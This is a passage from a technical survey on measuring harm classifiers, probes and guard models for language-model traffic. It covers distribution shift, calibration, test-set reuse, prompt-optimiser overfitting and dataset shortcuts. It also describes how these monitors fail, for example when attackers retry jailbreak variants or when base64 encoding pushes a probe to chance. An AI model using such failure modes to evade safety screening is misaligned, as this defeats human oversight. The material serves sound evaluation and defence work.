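Even these rates are averages over different kinds of item, so they change when the mix within a class changes. The hijacking detector's precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary benign runs, but 3.9% when all were hard negatives, meaning acceptable runs that are hard to tell from attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further testing flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks. If these cybersecurity requests grew from 1% to 10% of acceptable traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise from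 about 0.8% to 1.3%.

### When the texts change

The same averaging affects recall. Suppose three quarters of the harmful outputs in the development set are in English, where the classifier catches 90%, and one quarter are in French, where it catches 50%. Overall recall is 80%. If French grows to 60% of harmful outputs after deployment, recall falls to 66%, even though the classifier performs as well as before in each language.

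A language that is missing from the development set is harder to plan for, because the developer hasn't measured the classifier's performance in it. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise harmful requests and measured an AUC of 0.985 on held-out requests from the same dataset. The AUC fell to 0.802 when the requests were translated into Chinese and to 0.778 when they were translated into French. It was 0.987 when they were translated out of English and back, which suggests that the change of language caused the drops, rather than garbled translation.

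A change of language can raise the score. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on the reasoning that language models write before they answer, and all 18 had a higher F1 on the Chinese examples.

Longer requests can make a classifier miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short requests and tested them on requests averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or word fragments). One probe, which takes a weighted average over the tokens, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, because a harmful sentence contributes little to an average over so much harmless code. Another probe, which takes the highest values in the text, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long requests, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. The more tokens there are, the more likely it is that some will have high values by chance.

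A classifier's score also depends on the topic of the content. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models across eight domains and found that different models were strong in different domains. A high score on social-media content is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will screen content for a product in another field.

Outputs can also change when the developer replaces the chatbot, even if users' requests stay the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) collected answers from eight language models to the same 6,795 harmful queries and measured how often adding retrieved documents to the query changed each guard model's verdict on an answer. The rate depended on which model had written the answer, and the ranking of those models differed between guard models. Answers from Google's gemma-7b-it produced the fewest reversals for two versions of Llama Guard and the most for gpt-oss-20b.

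A new chatbot may also produce a new kind of text, such as reasoning. In *TRACE*, the 18 guard models had an average F1 of 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning. F1 depends on how common harmful texts are, so the four-point gap may not come entirely from reasoning being harder to classify. Even so, a developer who starts screening reasoning can't assume that the score for final answers applies to it.

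Updates to the chatbot affect probes more directly, because they change the activations that probes read. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated updates by perturbing the embeddings (numerical representations of text) that a safety classifier reads. Its main result, as cited by Luo and colleagues, was that the classifier's AUC fell from 85% to chance while its average confidence fell by only 14%. Real updates may not resemble the simulated perturbations, but the result shows that a classifier's confidence can stay high even when its predictions are no better than chance.

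### When the definition of harm changes

A new policy can change the score even when the texts and flags stay the same. In the running example, if a stricter policy makes ten of the unflagged acceptable outputs harmful, recall falls from 80% to 73% (80 of 110) and precision stays at 98.8%. If a looser policy instead makes ten of the flagged harmful outputs acceptable, recall falls only to 78% (70 of 90), but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 10% and precision falls to 86%. Accuracy is 84.5% in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which problem has arisen.

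Public benchmarks appear to differ in how strictly they define unsafe content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores the largest Qwen Guard model twice, counting its "controversial" verdicts first as unsafe and then as safe. The switch lowered F1 from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis benchmark but raised it from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Aegis apparently applies the stricter standard, so a developer who chose the better setting on one benchmark would have chosen the lower-scoring one for the other.

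Changing the annotators can have a similar effect, even when the policy stays the same. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled requests from the WildGuardMix dataset. They kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have an accuracy of 72.5% on the new labels.

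*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why annotators disagree. They may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the request when the instructions ask about the answer. The policy may be ambiguous about cases such as offensive language quoted for teaching. Or annotators may hold different values. Better training can fix misunderstandings and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, but when values differ, the developer has to decide whose judgement the classifier should follow.

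Giving the classifier the new policy at run time helps only if the classifier applies it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested guard models for images and found that existing ones often detected risky content but did not reliably change their decisions when the policy changed.

Changed labels are also harder to correct for than changed proportions. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both with a classifier that sorts users' requests by purpose and abstains when unsure, with a target precision of 90%. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old examples to match the new proportions raised it to 93.5%, though the classifier then handled only 45.5% of traffic. A second test turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting can't correct for this because the texts look the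 same as before. Fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% under a 5% change, with the classifier handling about half of traffic. Under a 10% change, the procedure abstained on everything.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

When a classifier performs worse on new traffic, it may no longer reliably rank harmful items above acceptable ones. Or the ranking may be intact, but a given output score no longer indicates the same probability of harm, or the old threshold is no longer suitable.

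A simple model illustrates the difference between ranking outputs well and classifying them well at a given threshold. In this model, scores for acceptable outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 3.17 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 reproduces the running example.

| Change in scores | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
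|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.0% | 0.987 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 91% | 3.4% | 0.987 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 63% | 0.2% | 0.987 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 44% | 1.0% | 0.937 |

If all scores rise together, false flags more than triple but AUC doesn't change. The developer can undo the increase by raising the threshold. If only the scores of harmful examples fall, they overlap more with the scores of harmless ones, and every threshold gives a worse trade-off than before. AUC drops by only 0.05 in this case, while recall nearly halves.

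Threshold errors of this kind occur in real detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports that thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts gave one detector rates of 11.6% to 27.2% on real users' prompts. It also reports that on one family of attacks, the same detector had an AUC of 0.942 but a recall of only 11%. Lowering the threshold raised recall to 100% and the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the original threshold.

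A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 90% of the items scored 0.9 are harmful. A change in prevalence breaks calibration even when ranking, recall and the false-positive rate all stay the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard correction by Bayes' theorem, which converts the old score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If a classifier was calibrated on a set in which half the items were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, these become 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. An item would need an old score of 0.999 to have a 50% chance of being harmful.

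The correction works only if harmful and acceptable texts each look the same as before. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

Classifiers often rank well even when their probabilities are poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is correct. On datasets they hadn't seen, these models were still good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, but even the best-calibrated one had an average gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) likewise found that Qwen Guard was among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but gave less reliable probabilities than its overall performance might suggest.

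Luo and colleagues measured all three properties on WildJailbreak, whose requests are written in a different style from their probe's training data. AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Part of the fall in F1 came from a change in the share of harmful requests, which doesn't affect AUC. When they encoded both harmful and harmless requests in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, AUC fell to 0.51. A new threshold or recalibration would not fix this, because the scores barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

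### When people respond to the classifier

The changes so far could happen whether or not the classifier existed. But releasing it also changes the traffic. Users reword requests that it blocks, and attackers look for phrasings that it misses. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ, and define the model's performative risk as its average loss on those data:

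PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning the distribution of Z is fixed. Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the risk accordingly. If the current traffic arose under an older model φ, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Suppose a developer tests a new classifier on last month's traffic and it misses 20% of harmful outputs. This 20% estimates the first term. After release, half of the people seeking harmful outputs switch to a phrasing for which the classifier misses 90% of them. The overall miss rate rises to 55%, and the extra 35 points are the term in brackets. Testing on more of last month's traffic would not have revealed this increase, even though it was real traffic from the same product.

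When a classifier deters abuse, its precision falls. If half of the abusers give up, prevalence drops from 0.1% to 0.05% and precision drops from 7.4% to 3.8%.

An attacker also breaks the assumption behind every held-out test, which is that nobody chose the examples by looking at the classifier's errors. The attacker tries variants until one gets through. If the classifier catches each variant with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real variants resemble one another, so an attacker may need more attempts. But once a phrasing works, the attacker can reuse and share it, and recall on that part of the traffic may be close to zero. A larger test set would estimate the original 80% more precisely, but wouldn't make it a better forecast. Kramár and colleagues say that their improved probes don't significantly reduce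 the success of adaptive attacks.

Attacks also change for reasons unrelated to a particular classifier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the following months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, even though the study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts kept it accurate, because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The researchers warn that this retraining fails for completely new attacks.

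Perdomo and colleagues study whether retraining can also keep up with people who respond to the classifier. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, but another model, if deployed, might do better on the data it would produce.

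Harm screening often violates these assumptions. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex, and a small update that blocks one jailbreak can send attackers to a completely different one. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model again produces the same data, but attackers remember what worked last time.

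## Fresh test sets: how much accuracy is lost to reuse alone

Researchers have measured the effect of test-set reuse alone by collecting new labelled examples from the original source. They first did this for image classifiers, after almost a decade of tuning on the same test images.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, much less varied than ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images, as students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for images from about the same years as the originals,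 then paid crowdworkers to pick out those that showed the named object.

Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a standard network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
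| CIFAR-10 | Method from before modern networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the 95% interval for a score on 10,000 images is at most about one point either side. The models also stayed in nearly the same order, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

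CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The slopes are evidence against reuse as the main cause of the drop. Each point gained on the original test images came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Developers of later models had more published scores to tune against, so those models should be the most closely fitted to the original images. If this fitting had produced much of their apparent progress, each point gained on the original images would have come with less than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

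They also give a simple model of how harder images could produce such a line. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole set is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Suppose the new images are harder, which lowers the quantity inside Φ by 0.4 for every classifier. A classifier that scored 95% on the original images then scores 89.3%, and one that scored 85% scores 73.8%. The weaker classifier loses about twice as many points, so a line through the two has a slope of about 1.6 when new accuracy is plotted against original accuracy, even without any overfitting.

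The slopes don't rule out every kind of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues point out, all the models might have lost roughly the same number of points to reuse, which would leave the slope unchanged.

### How noisy matching made the new images harder

Part of the drop came from the way Recht and colleagues selected the new ImageNet images. They measured each image's selection frequency, which is the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it showed the named object. They built three versions of the test set from the same candidates.

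| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the first version's images were harder than their selection frequencies suggested. That version had looked like the fairest comparison because the original images averaged 71%. About ten people had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Typical Flickr candidates were also less clear than ImageNet's images, which its creators had already filtered, so a Flickr image with a high measured frequency was more likely to have been overrated by chance.

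When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge each image, the original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained. If the correction is right, reuse and all other differences between the two sets together account for those 3.6 points.

The same problem can affect a team that rebuilds a harm test set by matching annotator agreement. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new examples resemble the originals, and the rest resemble unfiltered candidates. The number of annotators per example is n, and α and β describe the spread of the candidates' true agreement rates. With α = β = 2, ten annotators give a share of 71% and three give only 43%. A classifier would score lower on such a set even if its developer had never overfitted.

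### Competitions and question answering

Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, offers a cleaner comparison because organisers often split one pool of examples in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two scores in 120 competitions, covering many kinds of data and model, and found little overfitting. According to a later review, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), the analysis attributed poor results on private data more to differences between the two parts than to reuse. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move together over time, though both vary considerably.

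In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt used to test the Ladder, the public part had 3,600 examples and the private part had 8,400. The 50 leading entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that the public part happened to contain more hard examples.

One exception is a Kaggle competition to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, where one team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final, private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. Its public results peaked sharply at one setting where its private results had no such peak.

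Small datasets are another exception. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* describes earlier work in which scores were often lower on test data than on validation data, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer. More rounds of tuning did not widen the gap, which suggests that dataset size mattered more than the length of the search.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports a similar exercise for language models, using SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers wrote new questions about Wikipedia to test for overfitting and found no evidence of it. They also wrote questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews to test the effect of a new source. People's scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on these, but the models' scores fell much more on two of the three.

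### Why reuse did so little damage

The worst-case bounds allow far more overfitting than these studies found, partly because the competing models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a test set can be reused more times before overfitting when the models make similar predictions. Like the 50 correlated prompts, models that share mistakes differ less in score by chance, so picking the top scorer overstates accuracy by less.

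Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model's settings on the test set inflates its reported accuracy. They trained each of eight models with 30 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and training length. For each model, they picked the combination that scored best on a validation set and the one that scored best on the test set, then compared the two picks' test-set scores. They repeated this 30 times per model with new splits of the data. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, depending on the model. In 48% of the comparisons there was no difference, almost always because both methods had picked the same combination.

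The inflation was about ten times as large on MRPC, a language task with 4,076 examples. A model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, so there are only two labels, as in harm screening. Choosing on the test set added 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the two methods tied in only 13% of comparisons. Even so, the ranking of the eight models barely changed. Fregonara and colleagues caution that random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, and a search that does could overfit more.

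### When better scores carry over to new data

In Recht and colleagues' experiment, the original scores were too high but ranked the models almost correctly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern under larger changes in the data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Models that were more accurate on the original data were usually more accurate on the changed data too, across model designs, settings, training-set sizes and lengths of training. A developer can therefore use development scores to choose between classifiers, even if those scores predict accuracy after deployment poorly.

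The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for a dataset of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation, so that the models that score best on the original data score worst on new data. Shortcuts, which are features that predict the label only in the original data, can have the same effect.

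HaloGuard's mislabelled benchmarks and its early tendency to judge the request show that harm-screening data can have both problems. The guard model with the best development score therefore may not be the best one on a new kind of traffic.

### Automatic prompt searches on small sets

The studies that found little accuracy lost to reuse mostly used thousands of test examples. A team tuning a prompted classifier may have only a few hundred, and an optimiser can try dozens of prompts on them.

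A few examples are not enough to identify the best prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested prompt selection by cross-validation, and by a related criterion, on models up to the size of the original GPT-3. The chosen prompts were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones available. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. This loss of real accuracy is separate from any exaggeration in the reported score.

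Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much development scores exaggerate accuracy when the development set is reused. In their main experiment, a language model rewrote its own instructions over 20 rounds, producing four new versions each time. A program kept the best new version if it beat the current one on a development set, which was the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 held-out questions. The three tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics. The final development score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 development examples, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

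They also tracked how much of the exaggeration built up during the search, excluding any luck in the starting score. In the later rounds, this part averaged 13.6 points with 16 examples, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the last two figures would be 6.8 and 3.4. It therefore shrank about as much as expected from 16 to 64 examples, and more than expected from 64 to 256.

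The exaggeration matters most when the starting prompt is already good, because little real improvement is left to find. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a similar pattern on a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay. GPT-5 had three rounds to improve the prompt and saw the validation examples as feedback.

| Study and task | Examples used to choose | Gain on those examples | Gain on held-out examples |
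|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, TREC, good starting prompt | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Same task | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Hu and Tang, Banking77, good starting prompt | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Same task | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

The hearsay test set had only 49 examples, so the held-out changes of −2.0 and 2.0 points amount to one example each. Across all 17 runs in which Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser changed the prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 points on test data, so most of the improvement carried over to the test data.

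Validation scores also exaggerate the gains from widely used prompt optimisers. One of these, GEPA, uses a language model to study a prompt's failures and rewrite the prompt. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA 16 validation examples from Banking77, the prompt's validation score rose by 18.8 points and its held-out accuracy by 1.2. With 256 examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points on all three tasks tested. But the larger set did not reliably produce better prompts, partly because GEPA could try far more prompts with the same amount of computation when each trial used only 16 examples.

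Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt didn't solve the problem. With 16 examples, requiring a statistically significant improvement lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on TREC. The Ladder's milder rule wasn't tested, but it could also reject useful changes on a very small set. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused examples worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

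A small development set can also hide a real difference. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested two versions of the prompts for a language-model judge that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Both versions got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples one got ten more right than the other, a difference of 8.3 points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The average score on the held-out tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the smaller gain to a noisy judge and the small sample.

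*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports no sign of overfitting after 100 optimisation steps on 30 training examples, but the training score was about the same after ten passes through the examples as after one, so the optimiser had hardly fitted them at all. By contrast, *MAGE* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% after optimisation on 30 examples, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. *MAGE* calls this severe overfitting, but a low test score alone doesn't show whether a prompt fits its training examples too closely or performs badly everywhere.

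Tuning can also make a prompt less robust to changes in the data. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions based on particular examples. Such a prompt may do well on held-out examples from the original source but worse on related tasks, so a fresh test set from that source would not reveal the loss. In Recht and colleagues' identity, the loss would count towards the distribution gap, even though tuning caused it.

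### The evidence on harm classifiers

The closest test on harm classifiers is in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026). Its method looks for the prompt that flags the fewest acceptable items while keeping recall above a chosen minimum. One of the datasets, BIPIA, tests whether a prompted classifier can spot malicious instructions hidden in a document. The researchers ran the method on 903 attacks and 897 harmless documents, then tested the prompts it chose on 294 attacks and 303 harmless documents.

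| Minimum recall | Prompts considered | Recall when choosing | Recall on test set | False-positive rate when choosing | False-positive rate on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 88% | 89% | 19% | 17% |
| 70% | 40 | 80% | 76% | 15% | 16% |
| 70% | 80 | 86% | 84% | 14% | 16% |

The differences are small and go in both directions, and chance alone could produce them with 294 test attacks. In a check with 50 new data splits at each minimum recall, the method returned a prompt 99 times out of 100, and all 99 prompts met their minimum on the test set.

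But this tuning had safeguards that ordinary tuning lacks. The optimiser saw only a separate training set, and a version of the reusable holdout limited what it could learn about the 903 attacks. The method did not use the 897 harmless documents until the final choice. The results show that selection with these safeguards works with about 1,800 labels, but they do not show that a developer can safely rewrite a prompt 80 times against 200 labels.

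With this protection, the method can also fail to certify any prompt when labels are scarce. Jawad and colleagues tested a simpler version on another dataset, with 149 attacks available for choosing a prompt. This version drew up 20 prompts in advance and then tested them, but it could not certify any of them at 90% recall with either of the two models used as the classifier.

No published study appears to have run an ordinary prompt optimiser on a few hundred harm labels and then scored the chosen prompt on new examples from the same source. HaloGuard's split-half check covered only thresholds.

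Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide is the number of labelled examples used to calculate each rate. Recall depends only on the harmful examples, so a set of 200 with 20 harmful outputs is closer to Hu and Tang's 16-example case than to their 256-example case. If 50 equally good prompts have a true recall of 80% and errors correlated at 0.8, as in the earlier calculation, the highest measured recall among them would exceed the true figure by about 9 points on average with 20 harmful examples, 4 points with 100 and 1.3 points with 900.

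## Harm classifiers tested on data from other sources

Testing a classifier on data from a new source measures the distribution gap, which fresh examples from the original source can't reveal. In several such tests of harm classifiers, accuracy fell by anywhere from about one percentage point to 57. Most of the tests cover requests, so they are only indirect evidence about screening outputs.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

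*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads. The acceptable prompts come from sources such as company emails and collections of ordinary instructions. Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and scored them in three ways.

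| Test | What the probe saw in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | Other examples from every dataset | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six datasets | Other examples from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Nothing from the dataset it is tested on | 0.912 |

An acceptable prompt outscored a malicious one in about 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation, but in 8.8% of pairs when whole datasets were left out of training. The problem did not show up on the official test sets, even though the probe had never seen their examples. The drop in performance is therefore part of the distribution gap in Recht and colleagues' identity.

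The leave-one-dataset-out figure pools scores from separately trained probes. Some of the drop may come from probes scoring on different scales, since the best threshold varied widely across the left-out datasets. But the same pattern appeared on three other language models, where the gap was sometimes larger.

| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
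| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models had almost identical cross-validation scores, so a developer could not have used those scores to predict which probe's performance would drop the most on data from other sources.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the dataset. For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the probe's accuracy on the test set with its accuracy when it was trained without any data from that dataset.

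| Dataset | Same-source test accuracy | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (acceptable emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

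Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so chance could account for its 2.5 points. The other large gaps are well beyond sampling error.

A probe can perform very differently on two datasets of the same general kind. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when it had not trained on them. Success on one language model also does not guarantee success on another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

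The same design choice can raise recall on one source and lower it on another. Fomin's main probe reads activations at the last token of the user's message. Reading them at the last token of the whole prompt instead raised recall from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails.

Leaving out one dataset can still understate how much accuracy falls on a new kind of harm, because a similar dataset may remain in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out the whole category of jailbreaks, or of injections hidden in data, changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

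### How a probe can learn the dataset instead of the harm

In Fomin's collection, the dataset a prompt came from often reveals its label, so a probe can use the source as a shortcut. Fomin merged a very small password dataset into a larger one, leaving 17 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely acceptable. A probe that recognises the formatting of the Enron emails can label them all correctly without learning anything about harm.

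Based on Fomin's counts, a classifier that recognised every dataset and always gave that dataset's more common label would be about 90% accurate on the whole collection. It could not tell a malicious prompt from an acceptable one in the same dataset, and it would have no basis for judging prompts from a new dataset.

The activations contain the information that such a classifier would need. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations behind the 0.912 figure, and 96.6% of the time using sparse features, which a separate network extracts from the activations to make them easier to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

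To find out whether the harm classifier relied on shortcuts, Fomin retrained it on the sparse features with each dataset left out in turn and checked how much the weight w of each feature changed:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (w without that dataset) / (w with every dataset)

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A low or negative value means its weight depended on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 did on Gemma-3-27B. The 0.5 cut-off is a choice. A cut-off of 0.3 would count 14% of the features as shortcuts, and a cut-off of 0.7 would count 56%. Six of the 14 Llama features separated malicious from acceptable prompts well in the full collection, so a developer looking only at that separation would have kept them.

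These results show that the classifier gave weight to some of the available shortcuts, but not that shortcuts caused the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 features, pooled AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features carried similar information, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts are the cause.

The BELLS benchmark gives a simpler example of the same problem. It tests detectors on harmful and harmless questions, both with and without a jailbreak. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which describes the benchmark, reports that some commercial and open detectors flagged every question inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed harmful questions asked directly. Some of these products are designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful content, which partly explains the missed questions. The flagged recipe is better evidence of a shortcut,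 because it shows that the detector responded to the template.

### Single-class datasets and the fixes that failed

Fomin's collection may make shortcuts unusually easy to learn, because in most of its datasets every prompt has the same label. A developer might instead collect harmful and acceptable examples from the same product.

Fomin checked this by restricting the comparison to five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. The average accuracy gap, weighted by dataset size, was still 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. This calculation excludes BIPIA, a mixed dataset that is 95% malicious, and including it raises the gap to 41.1 points. Single-class datasets can even make the overall gap look smaller, because the probe labels some collections of ordinary instructions almost perfectly whether or not it has trained on them.

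The 12.5-point figure is evidence that the gap is not limited to single-class datasets. Mixed datasets can also contain shortcuts. For instance, if the same people wrote all the harmful examples in a dataset, their phrasing may predict the label in that dataset but not in others.

Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its training data. Six used Llama-3.1-8B, and the seventh used Gemma-3-27B.

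| Method | Average change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and acceptable examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
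| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

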